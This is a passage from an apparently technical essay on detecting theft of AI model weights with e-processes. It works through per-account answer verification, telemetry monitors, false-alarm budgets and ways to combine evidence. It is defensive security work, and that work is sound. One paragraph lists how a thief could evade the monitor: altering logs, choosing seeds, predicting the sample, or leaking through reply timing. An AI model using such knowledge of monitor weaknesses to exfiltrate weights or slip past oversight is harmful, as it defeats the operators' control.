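However, a test can sample a bad answer without recognising it. Every answer in the October test's attack streams came from the attacker, but in Brown and colleagues' scenario the thief has only 0.2% of the accounts. A service-wide sample would contain about one of the thief's answers in every 500, which would hardly change the average, so the operator needs a separate e-process for each account. To keep the total risk of a false alarm across 100 million accounts at 0.5%, the operator has to raise the threshold for each account from 200 to 20 billion. Because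 the evidence multiplies with each checked answer, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 4.5 times as many answers.

If the operator checks only 1% of answers, an account receives about 100 answers for each one that adds to the evidence. The operator can detect a leak sooner by checking more answers from accounts against which evidence is growing. Ramdas and colleagues note that basing such decisions on the evidence so far doesn't invalidate an e-process.

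The larger drawback may be security, because the verification server holds another copy of the weights. But that server only has to send out verdicts, so the operator can limit its outgoing traffic far more tightly than a normal server's. The method also fails if the thief can alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict the sample, and it misses data that leaves another way, such as in the timing of replies.

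### Could the same method work for GPU and network readings?

An e-process doesn't need independent readings, but its limit must hold whatever has just happened, which is difficult with GPU telemetry. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless 30-second windows, and half of all flags are followed by another. A monitor built for a constant 1% flag rate might multiply its evidence by 20.8 for each flagged window and by 0.8 for each of the others, for an expected factor of 1. But in the window after a flag, the expected factor is 10.8. Two flags in a row multiply the evidence by 433, so one harmless burst, such as a model loading, could set off the alarm.

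One remedy is to use longer units. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat a whole answer as one observation, so it doesn't matter how the tokens within it depend on each other. An operator could check whether a node's outgoing traffic over an hour was unusually high for the number of tokens it generated. If a leak raised the share of such hours from 5% to 10%, the evidence would reach 200 after about 260 hours, or 11 days. That is too slow for most direct copies, but it is less than the 16 days needed to copy a 14 GB model at 10 kB/s.

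Another remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and accumulate only the prediction errors. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) does this with models trained only on normal data. In one test, the method missed 0.4% of denial-of-service traffic sequences and wrongly flagged 0.8% of normal ones. It needed an average of six observations to classify an attack sequence and about 11 to classify a normal one. In a second test, where it had to tell one device's traffic from another's, both error rates were 1%.

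These sequences had at most 300 observations, so they provide little evidence about false alarms over months. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos argue that a good model leaves errors that are close to independent, but their main evidence is that the method performed well. They also assume that the operator knows the normal size of the errors almost exactly, but a software update would change it. The method also can't detect a change that makes readings easier to predict.

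Even with a sound e-process for every node, the operator has to choose which guarantee to give up. *E-detectors* would keep the monitors responsive, but *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that a detector with a finite average time between false alarms will almost certainly raise one eventually. If each of 1,000 nodes averaged one false alarm a year, staff would see nearly three a day.

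E-processes make it easier to combine sources, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they tend to rise together. An operator could average the evidence from recomputed answers, outgoing bytes and PCIe traffic without working out how the three are related. The average is at least a third of the largest of the three, so a theft that shows up in only one source could still raise the alarm.

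Before simulating any theft, an operator can test the false alarm guarantee by running the monitor on several months of harmless telemetry not used for calibration. If the evidence reaches 200 on more than a few of 1,000 nodes, the limits don't hold for that cluster.
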